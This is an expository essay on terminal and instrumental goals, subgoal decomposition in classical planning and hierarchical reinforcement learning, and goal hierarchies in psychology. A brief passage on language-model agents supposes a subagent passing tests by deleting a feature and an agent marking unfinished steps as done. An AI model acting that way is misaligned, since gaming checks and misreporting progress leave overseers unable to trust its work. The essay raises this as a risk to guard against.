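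If valuing something for its own sake is different from valuing it for its internal properties, a thing can be good for its own sake because of its relations to other things. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that this may be true of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen from the same shop would not have the same value. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes the traditional view, which treats the two kinds of valuing as the same.

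Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the main idea but thinks Korsgaard's categories leave gaps. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He isn't using the ring to achieve anything, but he doesn't value it for its own sake either. Langton would say he values it extrinsically, and would keep "instrumentally" for valuing a thing for its effects. She also notes that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do. People can also be wrong about a thing's value, like a miser who values money for its own sake.

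*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) treats mementos differently. It accepts that people value them non-instrumentally because they value the connection to a person in its own right. But it distinguishes objects that are themselves of ultimate concern from objects that contribute value to something larger. On this view, Rudolph could value the ring for its own sake even though his ultimate concern is the marriage. He might refuse to swap it for a perfect copy but throw it away if he discovered that the marriage was a fraud. Both accounts are consistent with this behavior, so they seem to differ mainly in how they use the phrase "for its own sake".

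Korsgaard also says that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes, on the condition that the instruments are useful. Someone may love an enamelled frying pan for itself, but only as long as she can fry with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article points out that a thing could then have value in its own right because it is a means, if this view is coherent. A terminal goal could therefore depend on a purpose without getting its value from that purpose.

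### Why it is useful to have ends

The pragmatist philosopher John Dewey doubted that there is any fixed list of things worth having for their own sakes. The world keeps changing, and the solution to one problem causes the next. Means and ends lie on a continuum, so what is an end in one context is a means in another. For example, a couple may save for years to buy a house, and once they have it, the house is a means to raising children.

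This seems right about how plans develop, but the couple could still always want something for its own sake, even if what they want that way changes over the years. Monroe Beardsley took the idea further and argued that nothing has intrinsic value. He claimed that nobody could know whether a thing had such value, so it could play no role in our reasoning. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, something may have intrinsic value even if we don't know that it does.

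Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, starts from the familiar view that means are useful because they lead to desirable ends outside themselves, and argues that having final ends is useful too. Someone with nothing to aim at is liable to be bored, for example, and a desire to avoid boredom can drive people to find things to live for. But Frankfurt doesn't think that anyone can choose all of his ends from scratch. A person can ask how he should live only if he already cares about some things.

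This is puzzling because an end that someone adopts to escape boredom looks like a means of escaping boredom. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, answers that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. His example is Kate, a teenager who badly wants to settle on a career. She achieves that goal by deciding to become a surgeon, and she comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls goals like settling on a career "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because people achieve them by acquiring other goals.

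The relation differs from the one between a constitutive means and its end. Someone who runs two miles for exercise is pursuing exercise by running, but when Kate goes to medical school, she is no longer trying to choose a career, because she has already chosen one.

Schmidtz thinks Kate's reason for pursuing surgery need not remain her reason for choosing it. A critic might disagree, but Schmidtz regards the critic's view as a claim about psychology, and often a false one. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly to help him get a university job, but he could presumably still want to write after he retires. He agrees that Kate still values having a career, but distinguishes valuing something from pursuing it as a goal. His car is always valuable to him, but he would have the goal of pursuing it only if the parking brake failed and it rolled down the hill.

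Schmidtz then uses these ideas to describe a circular chain of goals. People start with an instinct to survive, but their commitment to surviving can weaken if they have nothing to live for, so finding things to live for helps them survive. Once they have found such things, survival is also a means of pursuing them. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which is left behind once it has served its purpose.

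Schmidtz's circle differs from the empty one between the two rooms. Kate pursues surgery for its own sake, so her chain of "Why?" questions can stop there. The circle concerns why it was rational to acquire such ends, and its links rest on facts about how people stay alive. Schmidtz says justifying every link justifies the whole chain. This inference seems unsound, because the same circle could justify a man who lives for a family feud. The feud gives him a reason to stay alive, and staying alive lets him continue it. He needs another way to compare the feud with other things he could live for.

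### Ngo's gene analogy

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He asks us to imagine sorting genes in the same way. Instrumental genes would produce traits that help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes would be the ones that the others help pass on. The genes for chlorophyll in plants might look terminal, since they hardly ever change. Treating them as terminal would even lead to correct predictions, because the other genes do evolve in ways that help pass on the chlorophyll genes.

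There are no terminal genes. Some genes evolved early, and natural selection then favoured later genes that were compatible with them. Different genes could in principle do the job of the early ones, but almost any change to the early genes would break something that depends on them.

Ngo thinks human goals develop similarly. Children start with a few vague goals and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become goals themselves, and people then find strategies for achieving those. He would describe each goal by how much power it has over the others and how easy it is to replace, without a special class of terminal goals. On his account, people form their values while gaining skills and resources, rather than simply using those resources later to serve values they had all along.

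One reply is that some evolved desires are plainly terminal, such as the desire for the taste of chocolate or the desire not to die. Unlike an instrumental goal, a liking for chocolate doesn't depend on beliefs about what follows from eating it, so it can't be based on a factual mistake. Someone may still want chocolate despite having an instrumental reason to avoid it, such as the sugar.

Ngo could accept all this and reply that tastes are hard to replace, but how hard a goal is to replace is a separate matter from whether it depends on beliefs. One bout of food poisoning can end a taste for chocolate, even though the taste was terminal. A career that someone entered only for the money can be very hard to leave, because her house and her children's school depend on it. Ngo's measure therefore seems to add to the old distinction rather than replace it.

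Another reply is that the analogy predicts too much. Many people work for decades without growing to love their jobs, and others love an activity the first time they try it, without having taken it up as a means to anything.

Critics can accept that the account is accurate and still doubt that the process it describes is good. Suppose the founders of a small research charity hire staff, who hire more staff, until the charity becomes a huge company that mostly pursues profit. The new employees helped at first, and now the founders can't easily fire them. If the founders could have prevented this without giving anything up, they presumably would have.

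Another proposal is to distinguish managed from unmanaged goals. For example, an agent that wants caffeine might start a subprocess to get coffee, then decide to have tea because the coffee machine is broken. The subprocess should then stop rather than keep pushing the agent to go to a coffee shop. A goal is managed to the extent that other parts of the agent can limit which options the subprocess pursuing it considers, change the goal without that subprocess's consent, or weaken the goal when it gets in the way. An unmanaged goal is not subject to this control. Most goals would fall somewhere between the extremes, probably in two rough clusters. An agent can also rely on a subprocess without controlling it closely if it has selected one already disposed to cooperate.

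This proposal describes how an agent manages its goals, not why it has them. A dieter's love of chocolate is terminal but closely managed. A plan she adopted purely as a means may be unmanaged if nothing in her checks on it. The proposal comes from informal observation of how minds seem to work, and no experiment has yet shown that goals fall into the two clusters.

### When a goal loses its purpose

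These views differ most clearly about what an agent does when a goal loses its supposed purpose. Suppose someone took up running only to lower her blood pressure, and five years later her doctor convinces her that running makes no difference to it.

If running is still only a means to that end, she should stop, just as the shopper put away her car keys when she heard about the earthquake. If she keeps running, a defender of the ordinary distinction can say that she now enjoys running for itself, has found another purpose for it, or is making a mistake. With all three explanations available, the view is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which one to expect.

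Schmidtz would not be surprised if the runner carried on, because her reasons for running may have changed since she chose it. He also thinks it matters how a purpose disappears. If Kate had pursued surgery only for prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But her goal of settling on a career disappears because she has achieved it, and she still has a reason to do the work.

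In the other direction, stopping does not prove that a goal was merely instrumental. As with Korsgaard's frying pan, the runner might love running for itself, but only on condition that it is good for her. She would then stop when she heard the doctor's news, even though running had been one of her terminal goals.

On Ngo's view, whether she keeps running depends on how much of her life has come to depend on it. If her friends are all in the running club and she plans her holidays around races, she will probably continue, and more probably after ten years than after one. The ordinary account can explain this too, by treating the friends and holidays as new purposes, so it doesn't distinguish the two accounts. A better test would be to offer her a substitute. If the whole club took up cycling and kept the same friendships and trips, someone who ran only because so much depended on it should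 switch quite easily, while someone who wanted to run for its own sake would miss running.

The idea of managed goals predicts that if running is well managed, she will stop without much trouble once she decides to. Otherwise, she may find herself making excuses to go out or putting off rereading the doctor's letter.

The test is easier to run on a program, because a programmer can remove a reward and leave everything else unchanged. But the timing matters, because if the programmer removes the reward for leaving the second room in the earlier example, the program will keep walking through both rooms until it recalculates its stored values, just as it would if each room had its own reward.

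## How machines divide a goal into subgoals

A program can work out the value of each room when there are only two, but most problems have far too many states for that. The standard Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calculated that a computer trying a million twists a second would need about 700,000 years on average to solve one by brute force. People solve the cube by getting one part right at a time.

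Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to give programs the ability people have to work on part of a goal. The main difficulty is that the parts often interfere with each other.

### Means-ends analysis

One early attempt was the General Problem Solver, or GPS, the subject of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). Its central method, means-ends analysis, goes like this:

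1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an operator (an action available to the program) that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the operator can run now, run it and go back to step 1. If it can't, make its missing precondition a subgoal and apply the whole procedure to that.

Suppose a robot in a corridor has to get into an office. The difference between its current state and its goal is its location, and the operator that removes this difference is driving through the door. But the door is locked, so unlocking it becomes a subgoal. Unlocking it requires the key, which is on a hook at the far end of the corridor, so the robot's first action is to drive away from the office. Each subgoal is there because an operator further up the chain requires it, so it is always possible to explain why the robot is pursuing it.

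Some subgoals are about knowledge. In an example from Carbonell's *Where Do Goals Come From* (1982), a hungry planner decides to locate food, go there and eat. It can't carry out "locate food" directly, so it adopts the subgoal of knowing where the food is, and may then search or ask. The woman in the station has a similar subgoal, but she already knows where her medicine is and is trying not to lose track of it.

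Carbonell also describes instrumental goals that don't come from a particular step in a plan. A steady income helps with so many goals that getting one becomes a goal too. A planner may want to mislead an adversary, even if doing so does nothing else for the main goal. Means-ends analysis as described above wouldn't produce these goals, because each of its subgoals comes from an operator it has already chosen.

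Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he completed in 1960, goes through an example in which GPS proves something in logic. The letters stand for statements, and the program has to get from

S and (not-P implies Q)

to

(Q or P) and S.

The program has to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It first finds that S is on the wrong side of the "and". It looks up "change position" in a table and finds a rule for swapping the two sides, which gives "(not-P implies Q) and S". It then finds that the goal has "or" where this expression has "implies". Another rule in the table changes this to "(P or Q) and S". Swapping P and Q completes the proof.

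Minsky points out that the method depends on how specific the table is. If the entry for a difference lists fifty operators, the program is back to trying them one after another.

### How much work a subgoal saves

Ten choices at each of six steps give a million sequences. If the planner knows a state it should reach after three steps, it can search for a way to that state, and then for a way from there to the goal. Each search covers 10³ = 1,000 sequences, so the total is 2,000.

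The saving from subgoals grows quickly with the length of the plan. In Minsky's example, ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences. Four evenly spaced subgoals reduce this to five searches of four steps each, or 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 sequences. A planner could try a million useless sets of subgoals before finding a good one and still do about two billion times less work.

Using a halfway state reduces the search only if the planner has some way of finding that state. If it has 500 candidates and searches to and from each one separately, at 2,000 sequences per candidate, it is back to searching a million sequences.

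The two halves also have to be independent, so that how the planner reaches the halfway state doesn't affect what it can do next. A traveller may divide her journey into getting to the airport and catching the flight. The plan fails if the quickest way to the airport is to go straight there without stopping at home for her passport. "At the airport with a passport" would be a better subgoal. States in the Bellman equation have to be expanded in the same way when they leave out something that matters later.

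Even when both conditions hold, the 2,000 sequences only give the planner the best plan that goes through the chosen state. There may be a better plan that doesn't go through it.

Minsky suggests looking for subgoals by first solving a simpler version of the problem. Mathematicians often sketch a proof by assuming that all the limits in it exist, then go back to justify each step, so the steps of the sketch become subgoals. It also helps to check that a subgoal is possible before working on it, because a plan that relies on proving a false claim will fail. A geometry program by Gelernter and Rochester used diagrams for this check, since measuring a few drawings can quickly show that a claim is false.

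The wording of a goal can make it easier or harder to divide. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The two goals call for similar behaviour, but the second is probably a better place to start planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Once a planner has divided a goal, it has to manage a list of smaller problems. The Logic Theory program, a forerunner of GPS, mostly took them in the order it generated them. This rule is crude, but a program that follows it eventually reaches every problem, whereas one that always worked on the newest problem first might never return to the alternatives. Minsky thought that better programs would estimate how hard each subproblem was and how much it mattered to the main goal. They could also set a time limit for the main problem and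 divide that time among the subproblems, so that a minor one couldn't use it all.

### Subgoals that undo each other

Korf calls a set of subgoals serializable if a program can achieve them in some order without ever having to undo one. Having your socks on and having your shoes on are serializable subgoals because you can put the socks on first. If you start with the shoes, you will have to take them off again, but only one order has to work. The General Problem Solver (GPS) needs serializable subgoals.

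The Sussman anomaly is a puzzle with three blocks that shows how a program can run into trouble when it assumes that its subgoals are independent. It is named after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER built stacks of blocks in the early 1970s. HACKER started with that assumption and then tried to debug the resulting plan.

In the puzzle, block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

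Suppose the program starts with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it needs B on C, but it can't move B with A on top, so it has to take A off again.

Suppose the program starts with "B on C" instead. Nothing is on top of either block, so it puts B on C straight away. Now it has to get A onto B, but A is at the bottom of the pile, so it has to take B off C to free A.

The shortest solution is to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B. The first move is needed only to free A, so it is part of achieving "A on B". The program then has to leave that subgoal unfinished, achieve "B on C", and return to the first.

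Korf treats block problems like this as cases of nonserializable subgoals. Read strictly, though, his definition seems to make the anomaly's two subgoals serializable, because the program could move C to the table, then put B on C and never have to undo that placement. But if "B on C" is the only subgoal the program is working on, moving C first looks like a wasted step.

Korf describes fixing this by adding a subgoal for the bottom block. GPS can then build the tower from the bottom up, with "C on the table" first, then "B on C", then "A on B". He concludes that the interference comes from the way people had divided the goal and is not inherent in the blocks.

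Another remedy is to make the plans more flexible. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines two subgoals as trivially serializable, for a given class of plans, if every plan in the class that achieves one of them can be extended to achieve both. Suppose the program's plan so far is to put B on C. If it can only add moves at the end, it will have to undo that move. If it can also insert moves at the beginning, it can keep that move, adding "move C to the table" before it and "put A on B" after it. But flexible plans take more work to handle, so the paper recommends choosing the least flexible class for which most problems are still trivially serializable.

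Neither remedy works as easily on Rubik's Cube. Once some of the pieces are in place, a solver generally has to move them to position the others, and Korf found that all the published solutions did this. "Get one move closer to the solution" would be a serializable subgoal, but brute-force search was the only way he knew to tell when a program had achieved it.

More obvious signs of progress turned out to be useless. Korf took a smaller cube, with two pieces along each edge and about 3.7 million arrangements, and computed every arrangement's distance from the solution, which averaged 8.76 moves. He tried four ways of scoring an arrangement, such as counting the pieces in the right place and the right way round. For almost every score, the arrangements with that score were within 10% of the average distance, and the ones that looked closest to the solution were further away than average.

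Korf's own program, the Macro Problem Solver, avoids this problem by undoing subgoals temporarily. A macro is a sequence of moves that the program treats as a single move. While a macro runs, it may disturb pieces that are already in place, but by the end it has put them back and placed another one. The program can find all the macros for a puzzle in a single search from the solved state, in roughly the time it would take to solve one scrambled puzzle without them. However, its solutions can be long, in the worst case the shortest possible length multiplied by the number of subgoals.

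People chose the subgoals in these examples, but Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, describe a program that arranges them itself. Its search is "blind", meaning it has no estimate of the distance to the goal. The running time grows exponentially with a number called the problem's width. In many standard test domains, the width is small when the goal is a single fact, such as "B is on C". The goals in these tests usually combine several facts, so the program uses the same search to order the facts and achieve each one.

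### Combining the best behaviour for two goals

Learning the best behaviour for each goal separately and then combining the results can fail. Abel and Ho use a picture of a rat to show why. In one situation, the rat wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. In another, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Abel and Ho draw the best route for each pair.

Now the rat wants all three cheeses. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both of the small ones, because a detour to one side cancels out a detour to the other. The best route for the combined goal collects both small cheeses on the way. Abel and Ho write this as

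π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_(A⊕B)

where π*_A is the best policy for goal A, π*_B is the best policy for goal B, and ⊕ means combining them. The left side combines the policies, and the right side combines the goals and then finds the best policy.

Averaging is an especially bad way to combine routes. The rat could instead follow the first route, go back to the start and follow the second. It would get everything, but it would walk further than necessary and visit the big cheese twice. So the problem isn't limited to averaging, although it doesn't arise for every pair of goals. A program that controls a building's lights and heating can probably combine the best policy for each without losing much.

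The safe method is to combine the goals first and then plan. Abel and Ho mention work by Tasse and colleagues that makes this possible for many rewards by defining "and", "or" and "not" for goals. But planning for the combined goal from scratch requires the work that dividing the goal was meant to avoid. A designer has to decide which interactions between the parts are important enough to justify the extra planning.

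### Options and MAXQ

Hierarchical reinforcement learning has the same problem in a different form. An ordinary reinforcement learning program chooses one small action at a time, such as a step to the left. In a hierarchical version, it can also choose an option, which is a longer piece of behaviour with three parts:

- a starting condition, which says in which states the program can choose the option
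- a policy, which says what to do while the option is running
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

"Leave the room" could be an option. The agent can start it anywhere in the room, follows its policy to a door, and stops on the other side. A policy can also choose other options, so "leave the building" might use "leave the room" several times.

Options take different amounts of time, so the program has to discount them accordingly. If an option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

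r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′),

averaged over everything that could happen. Suppose an option walks the program out of the two rooms in the earlier example, with a reward of 0 for the first move and 10 for the second. With γ at 0.9, its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the value that the first room had before. The option hasn't changed what the room is worth. It just lets the program treat two moves as one choice.

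In 2000, Thomas Dietterich introduced MAXQ, which divides up the value function as well as the behaviour. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as building the value function of a large problem out of the value functions of smaller ones. The value of choosing a subtask has two parts:

value of choosing the subtask = reward expected during the subtask + reward expected afterwards, until the larger task is finished

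Splitting the value this way lets the program reuse the first part, which covers leaving the room. That part is the same whether the robot is going to the kitchen or the lift, as long as it leaves in the same way.

A constructed example shows the drawback. A robot in a room with two doors has to reach a charger outside, and it gets a reward of −1 for each step, without discounting. The room also has a hatch in the wall, but the designer has given the robot only subtasks that use the doors.

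| Way out | Steps to get out | Steps from there to the charger | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 3 | 10 | −13 |
| Right door | 5 | 4 | −9 |
| Hatch | 2 | 3 | −5 |

If the robot learns "leave the room" as a separate subtask, it learns to use the left door, since −3 is better than −5. It then does the best it can from there and ends up with −13. Researchers call this policy recursively optimal, because the robot does each subtask as well as it can given how it does the subtasks below it. Using the right door is worse for the subtask but better for the whole task. That policy is hierarchically optimal, meaning that no other policy that fits the hierarchy does better. The best policy overall uses the hatch, but the robot can't find it however long it trains, because it doesn't fit the hierarchy.

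The designer could replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, one for each door, and let the higher level choose between them. It would compare −3 − 10 = −13 with −5 − 4 = −9 and pick the door with the higher total. But the agent would then have two subtasks to learn, and it would have to learn which door to choose for each new destination. In a building with hundreds of doors, it might be better to accept a few extra steps.

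### Learning which subgoal to pursue

Kulkarni and colleagues combined options with deep learning, which uses large neural networks to estimate values directly from images. Their program has two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal based on the state and learns from the environment's reward. The lower level chooses actions until it reaches the subgoal or the game ends, and learns from a separate internal reward for reaching it.

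"Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning: Integrating Temporal Abstraction and Intrinsic Motivation" first tested its method without neural networks, on a row of six states. The program started in state 2, and the episode ended when it reached state 1. It got a reward of 1 if it had visited state 6 on the way and 0.01 if it hadn't. Moving left always worked, but half of its attempts to move right took it left instead. An ordinary learning program learned to go straight to state 1 for a reward of 0.01. The hierarchical program, which could pick any state as a subgoal, learned to aim for states 4, 5 and 6, and its average reward over ten runs was about 0.13.

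A score of 0.13 is better than it looks, because the best possible average is about 0.21. Even a program that always tries to move right gets from state 2 to state 6 only one time in five, and the hierarchical program was still choosing at random some of the time. Its comparison with the ordinary learner isn't quite even, though, because its current subgoal also worked as a kind of memory. The hierarchical program could switch to "go to state 1" after reaching state 6, while the ordinary learner couldn't tell whether it had already been there.

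The harder test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. The key is worth 100 points, and opening a door with it adds another 300. A standard deep learning program scored 0, and the best earlier program averaged 4.16. The hierarchical program reached about 400 points per episode after its lower level had trained alone for about 2.3 million steps and both levels had trained together for another 2 million. It learned to reach easy subgoals, such as the middle ladder, before it learned to reach the key.

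This result is good evidence that subgoals help when rewards are rare, since a program that almost never scores has little to learn from. It is weaker evidence that a program can find its own subgoals, because Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom detector that picked out objects on the screen, and the program only had to choose which of them to reach. They also listed features the program lacked, including a flexible memory and a way to interrupt an option before it finished. Later programs have got much further in the game, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

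### Subgoals written in words

A language model is a program trained to produce text. A language-model agent connects a language model to tools, such as a web browser or command line, and feeds the results of each action back to the model. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* quotes a 2024 definition of such agents as able to plan and act on goals "over multiple iterations".

Agents built on language models often write their subgoals as a list. Suppose a charity asks one to make its donation page accept euros. The agent might list four steps: find the code that handles currencies, add euros, test the page and publish it. While reading the code, it discovers that the receipts always print a pound sign, so it adds "fix the receipts" before "test the page". The list goes back into the model's input along with the latest results, and the model can cross items off or rewrite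 them.

Minsky long ago outlined a program that forms a plan and tries the first step. If the step succeeds, the program goes on to the next one, and if it fails, the program changes the plan or makes a new one. If a step is too difficult, the program applies the whole procedure to that step. The source of the subgoals has since changed. GPS needed a table of differences and operators, while a language model can suggest plausible subgoals for a task that nobody has prepared it for, though it may leave out something essential. GPS could at least check an operator's preconditions, because they were explicit.

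The later steps can go wrong too. Fixing the receipts may break the donation page, just as putting B on C got in the way of moving A. The agent may also cross off an item it hasn't completed. Kulkarni and colleagues' program had a separate component that checked whether the player had reached the object. A language-model agent may have to rely on its own reading of the results unless someone gives it a test to run.

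Handing a subgoal to a second agent adds another risk. If the second agent is told only to make the page pass its tests, it might do so by removing the euro option from the form. That would be the best result for the subtask but a bad one for the overall goal. Telling the second agent the purpose of the subgoal would help, though it would then have more to read and consider.

An agent's chance of completing a long task can depend heavily on whether it notices its failures. Suppose a task has twenty subgoals and an agent achieves each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It achieves all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If it always notices a failure and can try once more, its chance of achieving each subgoal rises to 0.9975, and its chance of achieving all twenty rises to about 0.95. If it notices only half of its failures, its chance of achieving all twenty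 is about 0.59. An agent without a written list of subgoals has to get through the same twenty stages, so the list doesn't reduce the risk by itself, but it does provide places to stop and check.

Training can improve an agent's plans as well as its actions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* mentions a 2022 result by Zelikman and colleagues, who improved a language model's reasoning by training it further on lines of reasoning that had led to success. Minsky quotes a similar proposal by Newell that a chess program, when it achieves a goal, should reinforce the rules that supplied the subgoals. In both cases, a useless subgoal can get credit because it happened to be part of a successful attempt.

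Compared with simply choosing the next action, setting explicit subgoals probably helps an agent with some models and tasks but not others. A fair experiment would give the same model the same tasks with and without a written plan, using equal computation. Otherwise the planning version could do better just because it produces more text before acting. A third version, which writes a plan but can't change it, would separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of revising. The experimenters should also record the first mistake in each failed run, since a missing subgoal and a badly executed one need different remedies.

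## How people layer and divide their goals

The General Problem Solver compared its present state with a goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. Control theory, which engineers use to design devices such as thermostats, describes a similar comparison that runs continuously. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. The heating changes the temperature the thermostat measures, so the process forms a loop. Psychologists who apply control theory to people treat the setting as a goal.

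### Loops that set the goals of other loops

In *A Feedback Model for Behavior*, William Powers (1989) used such a loop to reinterpret an experiment on rats. A rat had to press a lever eight times within a time limit to avoid a shock, and the shorter the limit, the faster it pressed. Powers assumed that the rat was keeping the chance of a shock near zero, rather than simply responding to the time limit as a stimulus. In his model, the rat presses faster when a shock is more likely, which makes the shock less likely. He adjusted two numbers to fit the model to this rat. With the same numbers, the model predicted how fast a second rat would press when one press was enough, with an error of about one press a minute. The second rat's actual rates ranged from about 4 to 13 presses a minute.

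Powers pointed out that data like these reveal little about what goes on inside a rat. Faster pressing quickly removes the threat, so a 1,400% change in the rat's sensitivity to shocks would change its rate of pressing by only 37%. An observer can work out what the rat is trying to avoid, but not how strongly it reacts to the danger.

Powers and his colleagues later described behaviour in *Perceptual Control Theory* (2011) as the work of many loops that run in parallel and form layers. In *Control Theory* (1994), Mary Powers, an advocate of the theory, explains that each level compares what the person perceives with a standard set by the level above. The standard keeps changing because the higher level is making its own adjustments.

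In a constructed example, a cyclist wants to stay one metre from the kerb. The upper loop compares this standard with the distance she sees, and its output is a direction to ride in:

direction away from the kerb = 10° × (1 − distance in metres)

If she is 0.8 metres from the kerb, the result is 2°. The lower loop takes this as its standard, compares it with her current direction, and turns the handlebars until the two match. As she moves out, the difference in the upper loop shrinks and the standard for the lower loop falls back to zero. If a gust of wind turns her front wheel, the lower loop can correct it before she drifts noticeably towards the kerb.

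Asking why the cyclist turns the handlebars moves up this hierarchy, as asking why did with the strap and the bag. But her immediate goal is a direction that changes from moment to moment, and she probably couldn't say what it is. The General Problem Solver's subgoals, by contrast, stayed fixed until the program achieved them.

Carver and Scheier (1982) proposed control theory as a framework for personality, clinical and health psychology. The top level of their hierarchy consists of "be goals", which describe the kind of person someone wants to be. A woman's goal of being a healthy person might set the goal of cycling to work this week, which in turn sets the goals of the feedback loops that keep her off the kerb. The theory is harder to test at higher levels. Her distance from the kerb is easy to measure, but there is no agreed way to measure how far she is from being a healthy person.

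### Three levels of abstraction

Psychologists often simplify the hierarchy to three levels. Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018), in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*, illustrate them with someone who wants to be healthy:

- Her superordinate goal is to be healthy. Goals at this level describe an ideal and are close to what people call values.
- Her intermediate goals include being in good physical shape, eating a healthy diet and getting enough sleep. Each gives a general course of action in one area of life.
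- Her subordinate goals include doing 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon and going to yoga on Thursday at four. They specify exactly what to do.

How abstract a goal is does not determine how specific it is. "Exercise more on the weekend" is a concrete, subordinate goal, but it leaves open what to do and for how long. Superordinate goals are also not always terminal, since someone may want to be healthy mainly so that she can look after her children.

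Researchers use the names differently, so the same goal can be subordinate in one paper and intermediate in another. Segar, Eccles and Richardson (2011), in *Rebranding exercise*, call the middle level "focal". In their scheme, lowering one's cholesterol is a focal goal, walking for half an hour five days a week is the subordinate goal that serves it, and a long life is the superordinate goal. Other studies use "subordinate" for the goal of a whole campaign and put "action steps" below it.

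### When people describe an act by its purpose

A person cutting an onion may also be preparing a meal and spending time with friends, just as the man at Anscombe's pump was moving his arm and replenishing the water supply. Anscombe was interested in how such descriptions of the same action are related, while the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner asked which one the person has in mind.

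Their answer, action identification theory, is that it depends on how difficult the action is for her. As Höchli and colleagues summarize it, people doing something new or hard think of it in terms of its details. As it gets easier, they shift to its purpose or effect, and stay there as long as the action goes well. For example, a nervous cook cutting an onion thinks of what she is doing as cutting an onion, while an experienced cook thinks of it as having friends to dinner.

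This claim is about how people describe their actions, and the cook's goals may stay the same. Höchli and colleagues know of no similar shift up a goal hierarchy as people gain experience. The nervous cook may want to please her friends just as much as the experienced one. If a researcher asks both what they are doing, their different answers may only show that the nervous cook finds preparing onions harder.

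### Asking "Why?" more than once

Interviewers can get past a person's first description of a goal by asking "Why?" and then asking it again about the answer. Market researchers developed this method, called laddering, to find out why people buy things.

Segar and colleagues used a short version in a survey about exercise. They randomly selected 400 women aged 40 to 60 who worked in clerical jobs at a university in the American Midwest, and 259 of them completed this part. Each woman wrote down her most important goal for exercising, then why it mattered to her and what she hoped to get from it.

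The largest group, 93 women, hoped for a long life or a healthy old age. Another 57 wanted a better daily life, with answers such as "sleep better" and "feel centered", and 53 wanted to be healthy now. Weight or appearance came up in 22 answers, and the rest fell into three smaller categories. Two people sorting the answers agreed on only 82% of them at first. Agreement reached 95% after the researchers revised the rules and trained a new coder.

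The wording of the instructions may have influenced the results. They explained superordinate goals through the example of a woman named Becky, who exercised to prevent disease and ultimately wanted "to live a long and healthy life". The most common type of answer was very close to Becky's. Asking "why?" once also didn't bring everyone to the same level of the hierarchy. Some women answered "lower cholesterol" or "lose weight", which are the researchers' own examples of focal goals.

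Asking people for their reasons can also change what they do. In an experiment that Höchli and colleagues cite, participants who thought about why taking vitamins mattered to them increased their intake over the next two weeks, compared with participants who didn't think about this.

A ladder of answers shows which reasons a person gives and how she connects them, but it is a less reliable record of what motivated her beforehand. Anscombe's test offers a partial check. If a woman says she exercises to live longer, an interviewer could ask whether she would stop if she learned that exercise made no difference to her lifespan. If she says she would carry on because she sleeps better, the interviewer has found another goal that the first ladder missed, although her prediction could be wrong.

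### How people choose a subgoal

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. In their example, someone leaving work has to post a letter but rarely goes to the post office from there. She could work out a direct route, or first head for the café where she stops every morning, if it is easier to plan a route from there.

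The model subtracts the cost of planning from the reward for the result. When the task is to reach a place in as few steps as possible, each part of the journey has the value

−(steps in the route + steps in the search for it),

averaged over the routes that the search might produce. The planner chooses the sequence of subgoals with the highest total. With made-up numbers, suppose that the direct route has 10 steps and takes 8 steps of search, while the route through the café has 12 steps and takes 4. The totals are −18 and −16, so she should go through the café. If she already knew both routes and didn't need to search, the direct one would be better by 2.

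A person uses the same places as subgoals on many journeys, so the model rates a set of subgoals by its average value over all the journeys she might have to make. The formula also treats one step of search as taking as much effort as one step of travel. This simplifies the calculation, though thinking about a street corner usually takes less effort than walking to it.

How much a subgoal helps depends on how the planner searches. A subgoal halfway along the route shortens most systematic searches, but it makes a random walk longer, because someone wandering at random may reach the goal without passing the halfway point. Correa and colleagues therefore tested several versions of their model. In the most successful one, the planner looks for routes of one step, then starts again with routes of up to two steps, and so on until it finds the goal.

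They compared it with two other theories of what subgoals are for. A model by Solway and colleagues divides a map into regions so that the best routes can be described as briefly as possible. A model by Tomov and colleagues looks for regions with many connections inside them and few between them. There are also simple rules for selecting subgoals that don't rest on a theory of what subgoals are for. One selects the place with the most connections. Another, called betweenness, selects the place that lies on the largest share of shortest routes.

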